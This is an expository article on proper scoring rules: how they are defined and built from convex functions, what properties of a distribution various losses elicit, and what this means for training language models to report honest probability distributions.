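# Proper scoring rules and the design of training objectives that elicit honest distributions

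## What a proper scoring rule is

A scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts. A forecaster assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and after one of the outcomes occurs, the formula computes a score from the forecast and the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who wants the highest average score can do no better than report exactly what they believe. An early proper scoring rule that is still popular came out of the US Weather Bureau in 1950, as a way to grade rain forecasts. *An Overview of Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, which surveyed 201 articles published between 1950 and 2015, found that the most common fields of application were weather and climate, prediction markets, psychology and energy.

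The same mathematics applies to training a machine-learning model. Training adjusts the model to do well on a numerical objective, and the choice of objective affects how the model expresses uncertainty. A model with good grounds for putting 70% on one answer and 30% on another may learn to report those probabilities, or it may learn to give the first answer every time, as if that answer were certain.

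### Belief, report and expected score

A forecaster has a belief p, which assigns a probability to every possible outcome, and announces a distribution q, called the report, which may differ from p. A scoring rule is a function S(q, y) that gives a number to the report once the outcome y is known. Higher scores are better here, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats scores as penalties to minimise, which only flips the sign.

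The forecaster has to report before y occurs, so the best they can do is compare reports by their expected score. To compute it, multiply the score for each outcome by the probability that p gives that outcome, and add up the results:

expected score of q = Σ p(y) · S(q, y), summing over all outcomes y.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give the standard definition in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Suppose a forecaster believes the distribution p and reports the distribution q. A scoring rule is proper if, for every p, no report has a higher expected score under p than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. A rule that gives one point regardless of the report is proper but not strictly proper, because every report scores the same and the forecaster has no incentive to be honest.

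### A worked example

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are right with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, so p = (0.7, 0.3). We compare the honest report, (0.7, 0.3), with full confidence in A, (1, 0), and an even split, (0.5, 0.5).

Accuracy, the obvious way to grade probability reports, can refer to at least two scores. One is the probability that the report q gave to the outcome y, S(q, y) = q(y), which Gneiting and Raftery call the linear score. It equals the chance of being right for someone who picks an answer at random according to q. If a forecaster believes A has probability 0.7 and B has probability 0.3, the honest report scores 0.7 if A is right and 0.3 if B is right, so its expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Reporting full confidence in A scores 1 if A is right and 0 if B is right, so its expected score is 0.7. The linear score is improper because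 the forecaster does better by exaggerating.

The other version of accuracy, the zero-one score, depends only on the mode, the outcome with the highest reported probability. It gives a point if the mode turns out right and splits the point when outcomes tie for most likely. The honest report and the exaggerated one both have A as their mode, so both have an expected score of 0.7. The zero-one score is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who is 70% sure of A can claim to be certain and still expect the same score.

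The Brier score is 2q(y) minus the sum of the squared reported probabilities, where q(y) is the probability the report gave to the actual outcome y. This equals 1 minus the squared error between q and a distribution that puts probability 1 on y. If the honest report is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, the squared probabilities sum to 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. The report scores 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82 if A happens and 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02 if B happens, so its expected score is 0.58. Full confidence in A scores 1 if A happens and −1 if B happens, for an expected score of 0.4. An even split scores 0.5 in either case.

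The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to the outcome that occurred. With natural logarithms, the honest report has an expected score of 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3, or about −0.61, and the even split gets about −0.69. Full confidence in A has an expected score of minus infinity, because it gives zero probability to an outcome that has a 30% chance of occurring.

| Expected score when p = (0.7, 0.3) | Report (0.7, 0.3) | Report (1, 0) | Report (0.5, 0.5) |
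|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score | 0.58 | **0.70** | 0.50 |
| Zero-one score | **0.70** | **0.70** | 0.50 |
| Brier score | **0.58** | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Log score | **−0.61** | −∞ | −0.69 |

A line of algebra shows that the honest report has a higher expected Brier score than every other report, not just those in the example. If the forecaster believes p, the expected score of a report q is Σ p(y)² − Σ (p(y) − q(y))². The report doesn't affect the first sum. The second is the squared distance between belief and report, which is zero only when q = p. In the example, reporting full confidence in A differs from the belief by 0.3 on each answer, so the expected score falls by 0.18, from 0.58 to 0.40. For the log score, the corresponding loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Frongillo and Waggoner, in *Recent Trends in Information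 Elicitation*, use it to show in one line that the log score is strictly proper.

Under the Brier score, falsely claiming certainty in A scores lower here (0.40) than an even split, which expresses complete ignorance (0.50). Claiming certainty would score higher only if A's true probability were above 0.75.

The honest forecaster does better on average, but not on every question. A is right seven times in ten, and then the exaggerating forecaster scores 1 and the honest one 0.82. The other three times, the honest forecaster scores 0.02 and the exaggerating one scores −1, a large enough gap to put the honest forecaster ahead overall.

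### Calibration

People often judge probabilities by calibration instead, which compares each stated probability with how often the event occurred in the cases that received it. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise at every other level. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, ran this check on 85 rain forecasts. When the stated chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Higher forecasts did go with more rain, but the forecaster needed to adjust the probabilities to match the observed frequencies.

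Calibration alone does not make a forecast informative. Someone who announces how often it rains in a city every morning, as the chance of rain that day, will be calibrated but won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Gneiting and Raftery note that climatological forecasts, which report the historical record for the date, are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that they spread their probability too widely.

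A proper score can reward forecasts for distinguishing rainy occasions from dry ones, as well as for matching the overall frequency of rain. In a small example of Brier's, it rained on three of ten occasions. A constant forecast of 30% matches that frequency exactly and averages 0.58, measured as one minus the Brier score so that higher is better. The actual forecasts, which varied between occasions, averaged 0.81.

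Measured calibration can even rank the uninformative forecaster higher. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, considers two events with true probabilities of 25% and 75%, and compares a predictor that reports those numbers with one that always says 50%. Several common measures of calibration error have a higher expected value for the truthful predictor. One example is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency. The truthful predictor uses each probability only once, so each observed frequency is either 0 or 1, and the expected gap is 0.375. The constant predictor pools both events under one number, and its expected gap is 0.1875. The Brier score, in the form where higher is better, ranks the truthful predictor first, with an expected score of 0.625 against 0.5. With many such events, the calibration gap would shrink towards zero for both predictors, and calibration would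 no longer distinguish them.

### From paying forecasters to training models

In 1950, Brier was concerned that the systems used to grade weather forecasts were changing the forecasts. A forecaster who knew the system could work out which forecast would score well and announce that one, which was often easier than analysing the weather. Brier called this "hedging" or "playing the system". He wanted a scheme that would influence the forecaster "in no undesirable way", and thought he had one for probability forecasts. He wrote that anyone who tried to beat it by forecasting only zeros and ones would soon find that this didn't work.

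The log score followed soon after, and Gneiting and Raftery trace it to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. They say Winkler and Murphy apparently coined the term "proper" in 1968. Leonard Savage, a statistician who held that a probability is one person's degree of belief, then worked out much of the general theory in a paper published in December 1971, a month after his death. He wanted to know how to get an honest probability out of an expert, such as a doctor, or a geologist asked about an oil well. The next section covers how to construct proper scores in general.

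Some of Savage's practical remarks apply to more than paying experts. Sono (2006) quotes them at length in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a Japanese commentary on the last section of Savage's 1971 paper. Savage thought that regular practice with proper scoring rules could help train people to work out their own probabilities, which he considered far from easy. He also defined an expert, for one purpose, as "a mechanism, possibly with human components, generating numbers", so an expert in this sense need not be a person.

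Meanwhile, statisticians were using the same functions to fit models to data. As Gneiting and Raftery explain, one can choose a model's parameters by maximising its average score on the observations. With the log score, this is the familiar method of maximum likelihood. Machine learning usually works with a loss function, which measures how badly the model did on an example and which training tries to minimise. Putting a minus sign in front of a scoring rule turns it into a loss function, and Frongillo and Waggoner describe the two as the same object. The log score, for example, becomes log loss. In an example from *Scoring Rules*, if it snows, a forecaster who gave snow a 30% chance gets a log score of about −1.2, and one who gave it 10% gets about −2.3.

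Work on training objectives still uses the vocabulary of incentives, which can mislead. An objective elicits a distribution if the model scores best by reporting that distribution. The model need not want a high score, or want anything. Wu treats a learning algorithm as an agent in this sense, because training optimises it for a score, and assumes nothing about its inner workings. Savage warned that large payments would lead experts to distort their reports according to their attitude to risk. This is less of a concern in training, because a procedure that maximises the average score is risk-neutral unless someone designs it otherwise.

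This reading needs two qualifications. First, because the model sees each question only once, its "belief" p is best understood, for training purposes, as a frequency. Among all the questions the model cannot tell apart, A is the right answer in 70% and B in 30%, and the score is averaged over that whole group. Second, propriety describes the optimum and does not guarantee that training reaches it. Wu states that, for this to happen, the ideal predictor must be among those the algorithm can represent, and the algorithm must actually maximise the expected score.

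### How a language model reports a distribution

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and usually draws one at random from this distribution. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the loss is minus the log of the probability the model gave to the token that came next in human-written text. Pretraining therefore applies the log score to the model's next-token distribution.

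Later stages of training often use reinforcement learning. The model writes a complete response, and a program, a person or another model assigns the response a number, called the reward. There may be no reference text to imitate. Researchers call the model in this setting a policy, which is a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. A policy gradient method samples outputs from the policy, then changes the model's parameters so that outputs with higher rewards than expected become more likely and the others less likely. Repeating this many times raises the average reward.

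Such a model can report a distribution over answers in two ways. One is through its samples. If the model is asked the question from the worked example a thousand times, and about 700 responses end in A and 300 in B, its answer distribution is about (0.7, 0.3). No single response shows this, so scoring the distribution requires collecting many samples or reading the probabilities from inside the model. A reward of one point for each correct answer does neither. Its average is the linear score of the answer distribution, which has its maximum at (1, 0) in the table above.

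The other way is for the model to state the probability in its response. It can answer A and add that it is 70% confident, or list both answers with a probability for each. A scoring rule can then grade the stated probability from one response as soon as the right answer is available. But the stated probability is itself sampled, so the model may write 70% on one attempt and 85% on the next.

A model's stated confidence can differ from the distribution of its answers. It can answer A in all of a thousand attempts while writing each time that it is 70% sure. Its stated confidence is then honest, but its answer distribution is (1, 0). This may be the right behaviour for someone who wants one good answer and an honest estimate of how likely it is to be correct, but it would be a poor result for someone who wants the samples to reflect how likely each answer is. An objective that scores only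 the written number does not reward the model for matching its samples to those probabilities.

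## How proper scoring rules are constructed and what they guarantee

The Brier and log scores are two of infinitely many proper scoring rules. Any convex function, meaning one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl, gives a proper scoring rule, and all proper scoring rules can be constructed this way. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces this result to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy and a 1971 paper by Savage.

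### From a convex function to a score

Let G be a convex function that assigns a number to every distribution q. The scoring rule that comes from G is

S(q, y) = G(q) + ⟨∇G(q), e_y − q⟩.

Here ∇G(q) is the gradient of G at q, a list with one slope for each outcome, and e_y is the distribution that puts all its probability on y. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The plane tangent to the graph of G at q has height S(q, y) at the corner where y is certain.

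The proof that this score is proper takes a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes p and reports q. To get the expected score, average S(q, y) over the outcomes, weighting each by p(y). The weighted average of the e_y is p itself, so

expected score of q = G(q) + ⟨∇G(q), p − q⟩.

This expected score is the height of the same plane at p. A convex graph never goes below a plane that touches it, so the height is at most G(p). If the forecaster reports honestly, the plane touches the graph at p and the expected score is exactly G(p). No other report can do better, so the score is proper. If G is strictly convex, meaning its graph has no straight stretches, each plane touches at a single point. Every dishonest report then has a lower expected score, and the score is strictly proper.

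Conversely, every proper score gives rise to a convex function G(p), the expected score of an honest forecaster who believes p. For a fixed report, the expected score is linear in p, so its graph is a plane. Because the score is proper, G(p) is the height of the highest plane at each p, and the upper surface of a collection of planes is always convex. Gneiting and Raftery prove this rigorously under the technical condition that scores are finite, except that a report may score minus infinity on an outcome to which it gave zero probability.

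The log score comes from G(q) = Σ q(y) ln q(y), whose slope for outcome y is ln q(y) + 1. Substituting these into the formula gives Σ q ln q + ln q(y) + 1 − Σ q (ln q + 1), which simplifies to ln q(y).

If G(q) = ½ Σ q(y)², its gradient is q, so the formula gives ½ Σ q² + q(y) − Σ q², which simplifies to q(y) − ½ Σ q². This is half the Brier score. Doubling G doubles the score, so G(q) = Σ q(y)² gives the full Brier score.

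A third choice, the length of the report, G(q) = √(Σ q(y)²), gives the spherical score, q(y) / √(Σ q²). The zero-one score comes from G(q) = the largest probability in q. The graph of this function is made of flat pieces joined at kinks, so the score is proper but not strictly proper.

### What a wrong report costs

The expected loss from reporting q instead of p is the gap between the graph of G and the plane:

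D(p, q) = G(p) − G(q) − ⟨∇G(q), p − q⟩.

Mathematicians call this a Bregman divergence. In the two-answer example with belief p = (0.7, 0.3), the Brier score's G has height 0.58 at p, and the plane that touches the graph at the report (1, 0) has height 0.40 there. The gap of 0.18 is the expected score lost by claiming certainty.

The squared distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, given earlier as the losses for the Brier and log scores, are both Bregman divergences. Some other familiar ways to compare distributions don't correspond to any proper score. One is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. It belongs to a large family of divergences, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that only the Kullback–Leibler divergence in that family corresponds to a proper score.

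Rearranging the definition splits the expected score into G(p) − D(p, q). With the Brier score, let the loss be the shortfall from a perfect score of 1. Averaged over many questions, it has two parts:

average loss = average of (1 − G(p)) + average of D(p, q).

The first part depends on which questions the model can distinguish, because p is the distribution of answers among questions it can't distinguish. The second part depends on the distribution q that the model reports, and it is zero only when q = p.

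Suppose questions come in two equally common kinds. A is the right answer to 90% of the first kind and 50% of the second, so it is right for 70% of all questions.

| Model | Probability given to A | Loss with honest reports | Added loss from misreporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell the kinds apart, honest | 0.7 on every question | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Can tell them apart, honest | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.34 |
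| Can tell them apart, overconfident | 1 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

The overconfident model has a lower loss than the honest model that can't tell the questions apart. A lower loss is therefore proof of honesty only when the models compared have the same information.

Meteorologists split the score further into the difficulty of the questions, minus the benefit of telling them apart, plus the penalty for miscalibration. For the overconfident model, this gives 0.42 − 0.08 + 0.01 = 0.35, and a calibration check measures only the 0.01.

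During training, the model's score is averaged over all questions. An error on one kind of question can't cancel an error on another, because D(p, q) is never negative. The highest average score requires the right distribution for almost every input the model can distinguish. Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem that only strictly proper scores guarantee this.

### Yes-or-no outcomes as a collection of bets

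When the outcome is yes or no, the report is a single number q, the probability of yes. Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that a proper score for such reports is a weighted mix of simple bets.

A bet with threshold t between 0 and 1 wins 1 − t if the answer is yes and loses t if the answer is no. Someone who believes yes has probability p expects to gain p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t, so they should accept the bet exactly when p is greater than t. Suppose there is a bet at every threshold, and a forecaster who reports probability q accepts all those with t below q. An honest report accepts every favourable bet and refuses every unfavourable one. A report that is too low misses some favourable bets, and one that is too high accepts some unfavourable ones.

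A proper score is the total result of these bets, each weighted by a nonnegative w(t), plus constants that don't depend on the report. The score is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has some weight. When G is smooth, w(t) is its second derivative, which measures how sharply the graph of G bends at t.

The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, 4. A forecaster who reports 0.7 when the answer is yes misses the bets with thresholds between 0.7 and 1, for a total loss of 0.18 and a score of 0.82. A forecaster who believes 0.7 but reports 1 accepts those bets even though they are unfavourable given that belief, and the expected loss is again 0.18. Only thresholds between the belief and the report contribute to this loss.

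The log score has weight 1/(t(1 − t)). This is also 4 at a threshold of 0.5, but it is about 101 at 0.01 and grows without limit as t approaches 0 or 1. The log score therefore penalizes small errors about rare events much more heavily. The zero-one score puts all its weight on one bet, at a threshold of 0.5. A forecaster who reports 0.7 and one who reports 1 would both take that bet, so they get the same score.

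Each threshold can also stand for a practical decision. If carrying an umbrella is a fifth as bad as getting soaked, the threshold is 0.2, and carrying one makes sense when the probability of rain is higher than that. A designer who knows which decisions the forecasts will inform can put more weight on those thresholds, and the score stays strictly proper as long as every interval of thresholds between 0 and 1 gets some weight.

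### Why pretraining uses the log score

The log score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, whereas the Brier score depends on the whole report because it includes the sum of all the squared probabilities. With three or more outcomes, the log score is the only smooth proper score with this property, apart from versions that rescale it or add an amount that depends only on the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery credit the general result to José Bernardo, who published it in 1979.

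Suppose the score for outcome y is s_y(q(y)), which depends only on the probability q(y) reported for that outcome. A forecaster who honestly reports their belief p must gain nothing by moving a small amount of probability from one outcome to another. Adding probability to y raises the expected score at a rate of p(y) times the slope of s_y at p(y), so this rate must be the same for every outcome. If belief shifts between outcomes B and C while the probability of a third outcome A stays fixed, the rate for A doesn't change, so the rates for B and C can't change either, whatever their probabilities. The slope of s_y is therefore a constant divided by the probability, which means s_y must be logarithmic.

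The argument fails with two outcomes because changing the probability of B also changes the probability of A. The Brier score for two outcomes equals 1 − 2(1 − q(y))², which depends only on the probability assigned to the actual outcome.

This property matters for language models because the number of possible texts is enormous. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10^450 possible texts of 100 tokens. The log score requires only the probability of the text that appeared, whereas the Brier score also requires the probability of every other text, so nobody could compute it for a whole text.

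A language model computes the probability of a text one token at a time, multiplying the probability of the first token by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so adding up the next-token log scores in pretraining gives the log score of the whole text. For example, if a model gives the first token of a two-token text probability 0.5 and the second 0.2, the text has probability 0.1, and its log score is ln 0.5 + ln 0.2 = ln 0.1, or about −2.3.

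Cen, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) that this kind of training is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's distribution and that of human text. By the split above, the loss cannot fall to zero even for a perfect model, because human text is unpredictable. Pretraining also elicits a distribution over what people write. If 70% of texts continue a sentence with a popular misconception, the best-scoring model assigns the misconception a probability of 70%.

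### Brier and spherical scores for language models

Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, made other proper scores usable by applying them to each next-token prediction separately. A model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so the sum of their squares is easy to obtain at each step. If every next-token distribution is right, their product is the right distribution over whole texts, so the honest distribution is still the unique optimum.

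They first trained translation and summarisation models from scratch with the log, Brier and spherical scores. The models trained with the log score learned fastest and gave the best results on all three datasets, and those trained with the Brier score did worst. They suggested that the log score did better because they had taken their training settings from earlier work that used it, and because it gives larger gradients early in training.

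The log score and the Brier score can have gradients of very different sizes. A model produces a raw number for each token and converts these numbers to probabilities. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities for 32,000 tokens. A small increase in the raw number for the correct token then raises the log score by about the same amount, but raises the Brier score by only about 1/16,000 of that amount. Optimisers that rescale gradients can make up for some of this difference.

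Shao and colleagues got better results when they first trained a model on the log score and then switched to another score for the last part of training. On English–German translation, BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, rose from 27.61 to 28.01 with the Brier score and to 28.07 with the spherical score. They also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open language model, on 52,000 instruction-following examples. Its average BLEU over four translation tasks was 17.6 with the log score and 20.9 with the Brier score.

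These gains are not evidence of more honest distributions. The researchers produced each translation with beam search, which searches for a single high-probability output, and BLEU measures the quality of that output. Fine-tuning with the Brier or spherical score on English–German improved both of those scores on test data but significantly lowered the log score. By that measure, the model's distribution had moved further from that of the reference translations.

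Later work has mostly applied proper scores where the log score is hard to use. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses a strictly proper score to train models that predict continuous vectors, for which the probability of the observed text is intractable. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) applies a squared score like Brier's to another kind of continuous language model. For ordinary classification, *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) builds and tests a new set of proper scores, but acknowledges that replacing the log score with another proper score is no longer new in itself.

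### Why the guarantee may not hold for a trained model

Training reaches the honest distribution p only if the model can represent p and the training procedure finds the globally optimal parameters. The guarantee also assumes unlimited data or, as Frongillo and Waggoner put it, more and more data.

Many real training sets contain each question once, with one recorded answer. On such a set, a model maximises any strictly proper score by memorising the answers and reporting each with certainty, because the data's distribution for each question puts all its probability on the recorded answer. Honest uncertainty on new questions depends on the model learning patterns that many questions share.

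If the model can't represent p, it has to settle for an approximation, and different scores favour different ones. Suppose p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the model can report only one of two distributions:

| Report | Expected loss under the Brier score | Expected loss under the log score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | **0.23** |
| (0.5, 0.49, 0.01) | **0.07** | 0.45 |

The second report, which is exactly right about the first outcome, gets the better Brier score. The first report gets the better log score, because the second assigns a probability of only 1% to an outcome that happens 20% of the time. More data would not change either ranking.

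Even when the model can represent p, training may not find it. Training usually adjusts the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that raises the score most steeply, and it can stall where no small step helps. Objectives with the same optimum can have very different slopes elsewhere.

Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) show this with a small example in *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*. The task is to infer eight unknown quantities from four noisy measurements, and the correct answer is a known bell-shaped distribution. They compared the energy score, a strictly proper score computed from samples, with their own coverage loss, which checks how often the truth falls inside regions to which the model assigns a given probability. The correct distribution is the only optimum of both.

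The example is designed so that training could get stuck with the centre of the distribution about two standard deviations off. A wider distribution would honestly reflect this error. The energy score barely changes with width at that point, so noise in training can easily drown out the signal to widen. The coverage loss changes much more steeply and pushes the model towards a wider distribution.

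The coverage loss is computed on a whole set of cases together, not averaged over scores for single cases, so it isn't a scoring rule and the example doesn't compare two proper scores. The example does show that a strictly proper score can give little guidance away from its optimum. The difference also appeared on two of three image-reconstruction tasks, on a test where a calibrated model gets about 0.67 and lower values mean overconfidence. On one task, the energy score reached 0.53 and the coverage loss 0.68. On another, only the coverage loss reached the calibrated range, although the energy score did better on a second measure of coverage. On the third, both reached the calibrated range.

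In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compared strictly proper scores by using reinforcement learning to train copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model, to state probabilities for yes-or-no questions about news events. The copies had the same 7,076 training questions and settings, and differed only in the score used as the reward. Two of the five scores, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), came from a family that lets the designer choose the threshold weights. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) concentrates it around 0.5. The table gives results on 965 new questions, with the paper's squared errors converted to Brier scores. For calibration error, lower is better.

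| Score used in training | Log score | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | **−0.513** | 0.669 | **0.043** |
| Brier | −0.519 | **0.670** | 0.057 |
| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.664 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.665 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.654 | 0.095 |
| No further training | −0.559 | 0.628 | 0.110 |

The log-trained model had the best log score and the Brier-trained model the best Brier score, but the gaps were small, and the main comparison used one training run per score. The clearer result is that the model trained with Beta(8,8) remained almost as poorly calibrated as the untrained model. The score's threshold weights may explain this. Its weight at a threshold of 5% is about 100,000 times smaller than at 50%, so a model that predicts 10% when it should predict 5% is barely penalized. Only 27% of the events in the training questions happened, so low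 probabilities were often the right ones to report. Honest reporting was still the unique optimum, but for many of these questions, moving closer to it improved the score very little.

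## Which properties of a distribution a single outcome can elicit

The scoring rules discussed so far grade a report of the whole distribution. Many training objectives grade a smaller output, such as one predicted number or one chosen answer. The objective then determines which summary of the distribution the model learns to output.

A property is any quantity computed from a distribution, such as its mean, median, variance or mode. A forecaster reports a value r for the property and receives a score S(r, y) when the outcome is y. The score elicits the property if, for every distribution p under consideration, the property's true value has a higher expected score under p than any other report. A property is elicitable if some score elicits it. Most of the negative results below hold because the score depends only on the report and one outcome.

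### What common scores elicit

Suppose a repair takes 1 day with probability 0.4, 2 days with probability 0.3 and 10 days with probability 0.3. The mean is 4 days, the median is 2 and the mode is 1. The 90% quantile, the smallest number of days within which the repair is finished at least 90% of the time, is 10. A forecaster who knows these probabilities has to name one number. The table shows the expected score of each candidate, with errors negated so that higher is better.

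| Expected score | Report 4 (mean) | Report 2 (median) | Report 1 (mode) | Report 10 (90% quantile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | **−15.6** | −19.6 | −24.6 | −51.6 |
| Absolute error | −3.6 | **−2.8** | −3.0 | −6.0 |
| Pinball loss at 90% | −1.8 | −2.2 | −2.7 | **−0.6** |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0.3 | **0.4** | 0.3 |

Squared error elicits the mean because the expected squared error of a report r is the variance plus (r − mean)². With absolute error, raising the report slightly moves it closer to every outcome above it and farther from every outcome below it by the same amount. The best report therefore has equal probability above and below it, which makes it the median. Pinball loss is absolute error with different weights for reports that are too low and too high. For the 90% quantile, the loss is 0.9 per unit when the report is too low and 0.1 per unit when it is too high, so the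 expected loss is lowest when about 90% of the probability lies below the report. Accuracy gives one point for an exact match, so a report's expected score is the probability of that outcome, which is highest at the mode.

The probability of a yes-or-no event is the mean of an outcome coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so squared error elicits it too. The whole distribution is also a property, and every strictly proper scoring rule elicits it.

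Gneiting (2009) points out in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that a score for a smaller property can also grade a full distribution, by computing the property from the reported q and scoring that value. The result is proper, but usually not strictly proper, because all distributions with the same value of the property get the same score. The zero-one score from the first section is an example, since it is accuracy applied to the mode of q.

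If every distribution has a single best report under some score, the score elicits that report, even if nobody chose the score for that purpose. A designer should therefore work out what an objective elicits before training on it. Gneiting illustrates the risk by comparing three forecasters on a simulated series of volatile asset prices. A statistician knows the process and reports the true mean each day. An optimist always says 5, and a pessimist always says 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist narrowly beat the statistician on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97. On absolute percentage error, which divides the error by the outcome, the pessimist's average was about 18 times lower than the statistician's. The optimist won on relative error, which divides by the forecast. The statistician lost on these three measures because, of the four Gneiting used, only squared error elicits the mean.

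Absolute percentage error elicits the median of a reweighted distribution, in which each outcome y has its probability multiplied by 1/y. Small outcomes gain weight, so the best report is often far too low. In the repair example, the best report is 1 day. Gneiting cites three surveys of businesses, published between 1995 and 2007, in which 44% to 52% of respondents used this measure to evaluate forecasts.

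The choice of loss also affects what a classifier's output means. If two labels are coded as −1 and +1, and the model outputs a number r, the hinge loss used by support vector machines is the larger of 0 and 1 − ry, where y is the actual label. When +1 has probability 0.7, the expected loss for r between −1 and 1 is 1 − 0.4r, which is lowest at r = 1. The best output is also r = 1 when +1 has probability 0.99. As Frongillo and Kash (2018) explain in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, the hinge loss elicits only the more likely label. The log score elicits the probability, which also determines the label. Classifiers trained on these two objectives may be equally accurate, but only the output of the one trained on the log score distinguishes 70% from 99%.

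The objective also determines what information about its input a model must retain. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026) proves that an internal representation is good enough for a given loss exactly when the property that the loss elicits can be computed from that representation.

If two kinds of repair each take four days on average, a model trained on squared error minimizes its expected loss by predicting four days for both, even if one is far less predictable.

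### Why no score elicits the variance

If two distributions have the same value of an elicitable property, every mixture of them must have that value too. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* credits this condition to Osband. In a mixture, the outcome comes from one of the two distributions, chosen at random, with a fair coin toss if the mixture is even. A model faces a mixture whenever it cannot tell two kinds of question apart. Mathematicians say that a property meeting this condition has convex level sets, where a level set is all the distributions that share one value.

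The proof is short. Suppose a score S elicits the property, and the distributions p₁ and p₂ both have the value t. Mix them with weights λ and 1 − λ. For any report r,

expected score of r under the mixture = λ · (expected score under p₁) + (1 − λ) · (expected score under p₂).

Suppose the scoring rule S elicits a property whose value is t under both p₁ and p₂. Reporting t then gives a higher expected score than any other report under each distribution, and therefore under any mixture of the two. So the property's value under every such mixture must also be t.

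The variance fails this test. An outcome certain to be 0 has variance 0, and so does an outcome certain to be 1. Their even mixture, a fair coin toss between 0 and 1, has variance 1/4. Any score that makes 0 the best report in both certain cases also makes 0 the best report for the coin toss.

The same example rules out many other measures of uncertainty. Every distribution over finitely many outcomes is a mixture of distributions that each make one outcome certain. If an elicitable property has the same value for all distributions that make one outcome certain, it must have that value for every distribution. When the outcome is certain, the standard deviation, the distance between two quantiles, and entropy (the expected log loss of an honest forecaster) are all 0, and the probability of the most likely label is 1. Each of these measures can take other values for other distributions, so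 no score can elicit any of them from one outcome if the forecaster reports nothing else.

### Eliciting a property through other reports

A forecaster can still reveal the variance by reporting the mean of y and the mean of y². Squared error elicits each mean, and the variance is the second minus the square of the first. In the repair example, the means are 4 and 31.6, so the variance is 31.6 − 4² = 15.6. Computing a property from other elicited numbers is called indirect elicitation, and the property's elicitation complexity is how many numbers a forecaster must report to determine it.

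Some properties that fail the mixture test still need only one report. The square of the mean fails because a distribution certain to give −1 and one certain to give 1 both have a squared mean of 1, while their even mixture has a squared mean of 0. But squaring a reported mean gives its value, so its complexity is 1.

Counting reports makes sense only if there is a limit on what one number may contain. Otherwise, a forecaster could interleave the digits of several probabilities into one decimal, and every property would have complexity 1. Frongillo and Kash mainly use a condition called identifiability, under which k reports are correct exactly when they make k specified averages equal zero. For example, r is the mean exactly when the average of y − r is zero. The complexities below use this condition, or a slight extension of it for labels.

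Many measures of uncertainty are the lowest expected loss that any report can achieve under some loss function, which makes their complexity easier to find. Variance is the lowest expected squared error, entropy is the lowest expected log loss, and one minus the probability of the most likely label is the lowest expected error rate.

To elicit such a quantity, have the forecaster report both a best answer a and the loss v that they expect from it. Grading v by its squared distance from the actual loss could backfire, because the forecaster might choose a worse answer whose loss is easier to predict. Frongillo and Kash avoid this with a combined loss,

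H(v) + h(v) · (L(a, y) − v),

where L is the original loss, h is positive and decreasing, and H is a function whose slope is h. For a fixed answer a, the best v is the true expected loss. The combined loss then averages H(v), which increases with v, so the forecaster should also choose the answer with the lowest expected loss. If the answer consists of k numbers, k + 1 reports are enough.

With squared error and h(v) = 1/v, the combined loss becomes ln v + (y − a)²/v − 1. Apart from scale and a constant, this is the log loss of a bell curve with mean a and variance v, a common objective for models that output a mean and a variance. This loss elicits the correct mean and variance even if the true distribution is not a bell curve, but the bell curve with that mean and variance may still describe the distribution poorly. For the repair, it would have mean 4 and variance 15.6, which puts about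 16% of the probability on times below zero.

Mixtures also give a lower bound on the number of reports needed to reveal the lowest expected loss under a loss L, because any reports that reveal it must also reveal the best answer. Suppose instead that such reports are identical for two distributions with different best answers. By the proof above, the mixture of the two distributions leads to the same reports, so all three have the same lowest expected loss. But no single answer is best for both distributions, so the mixture's lowest expected loss must be strictly higher, which is a contradiction.

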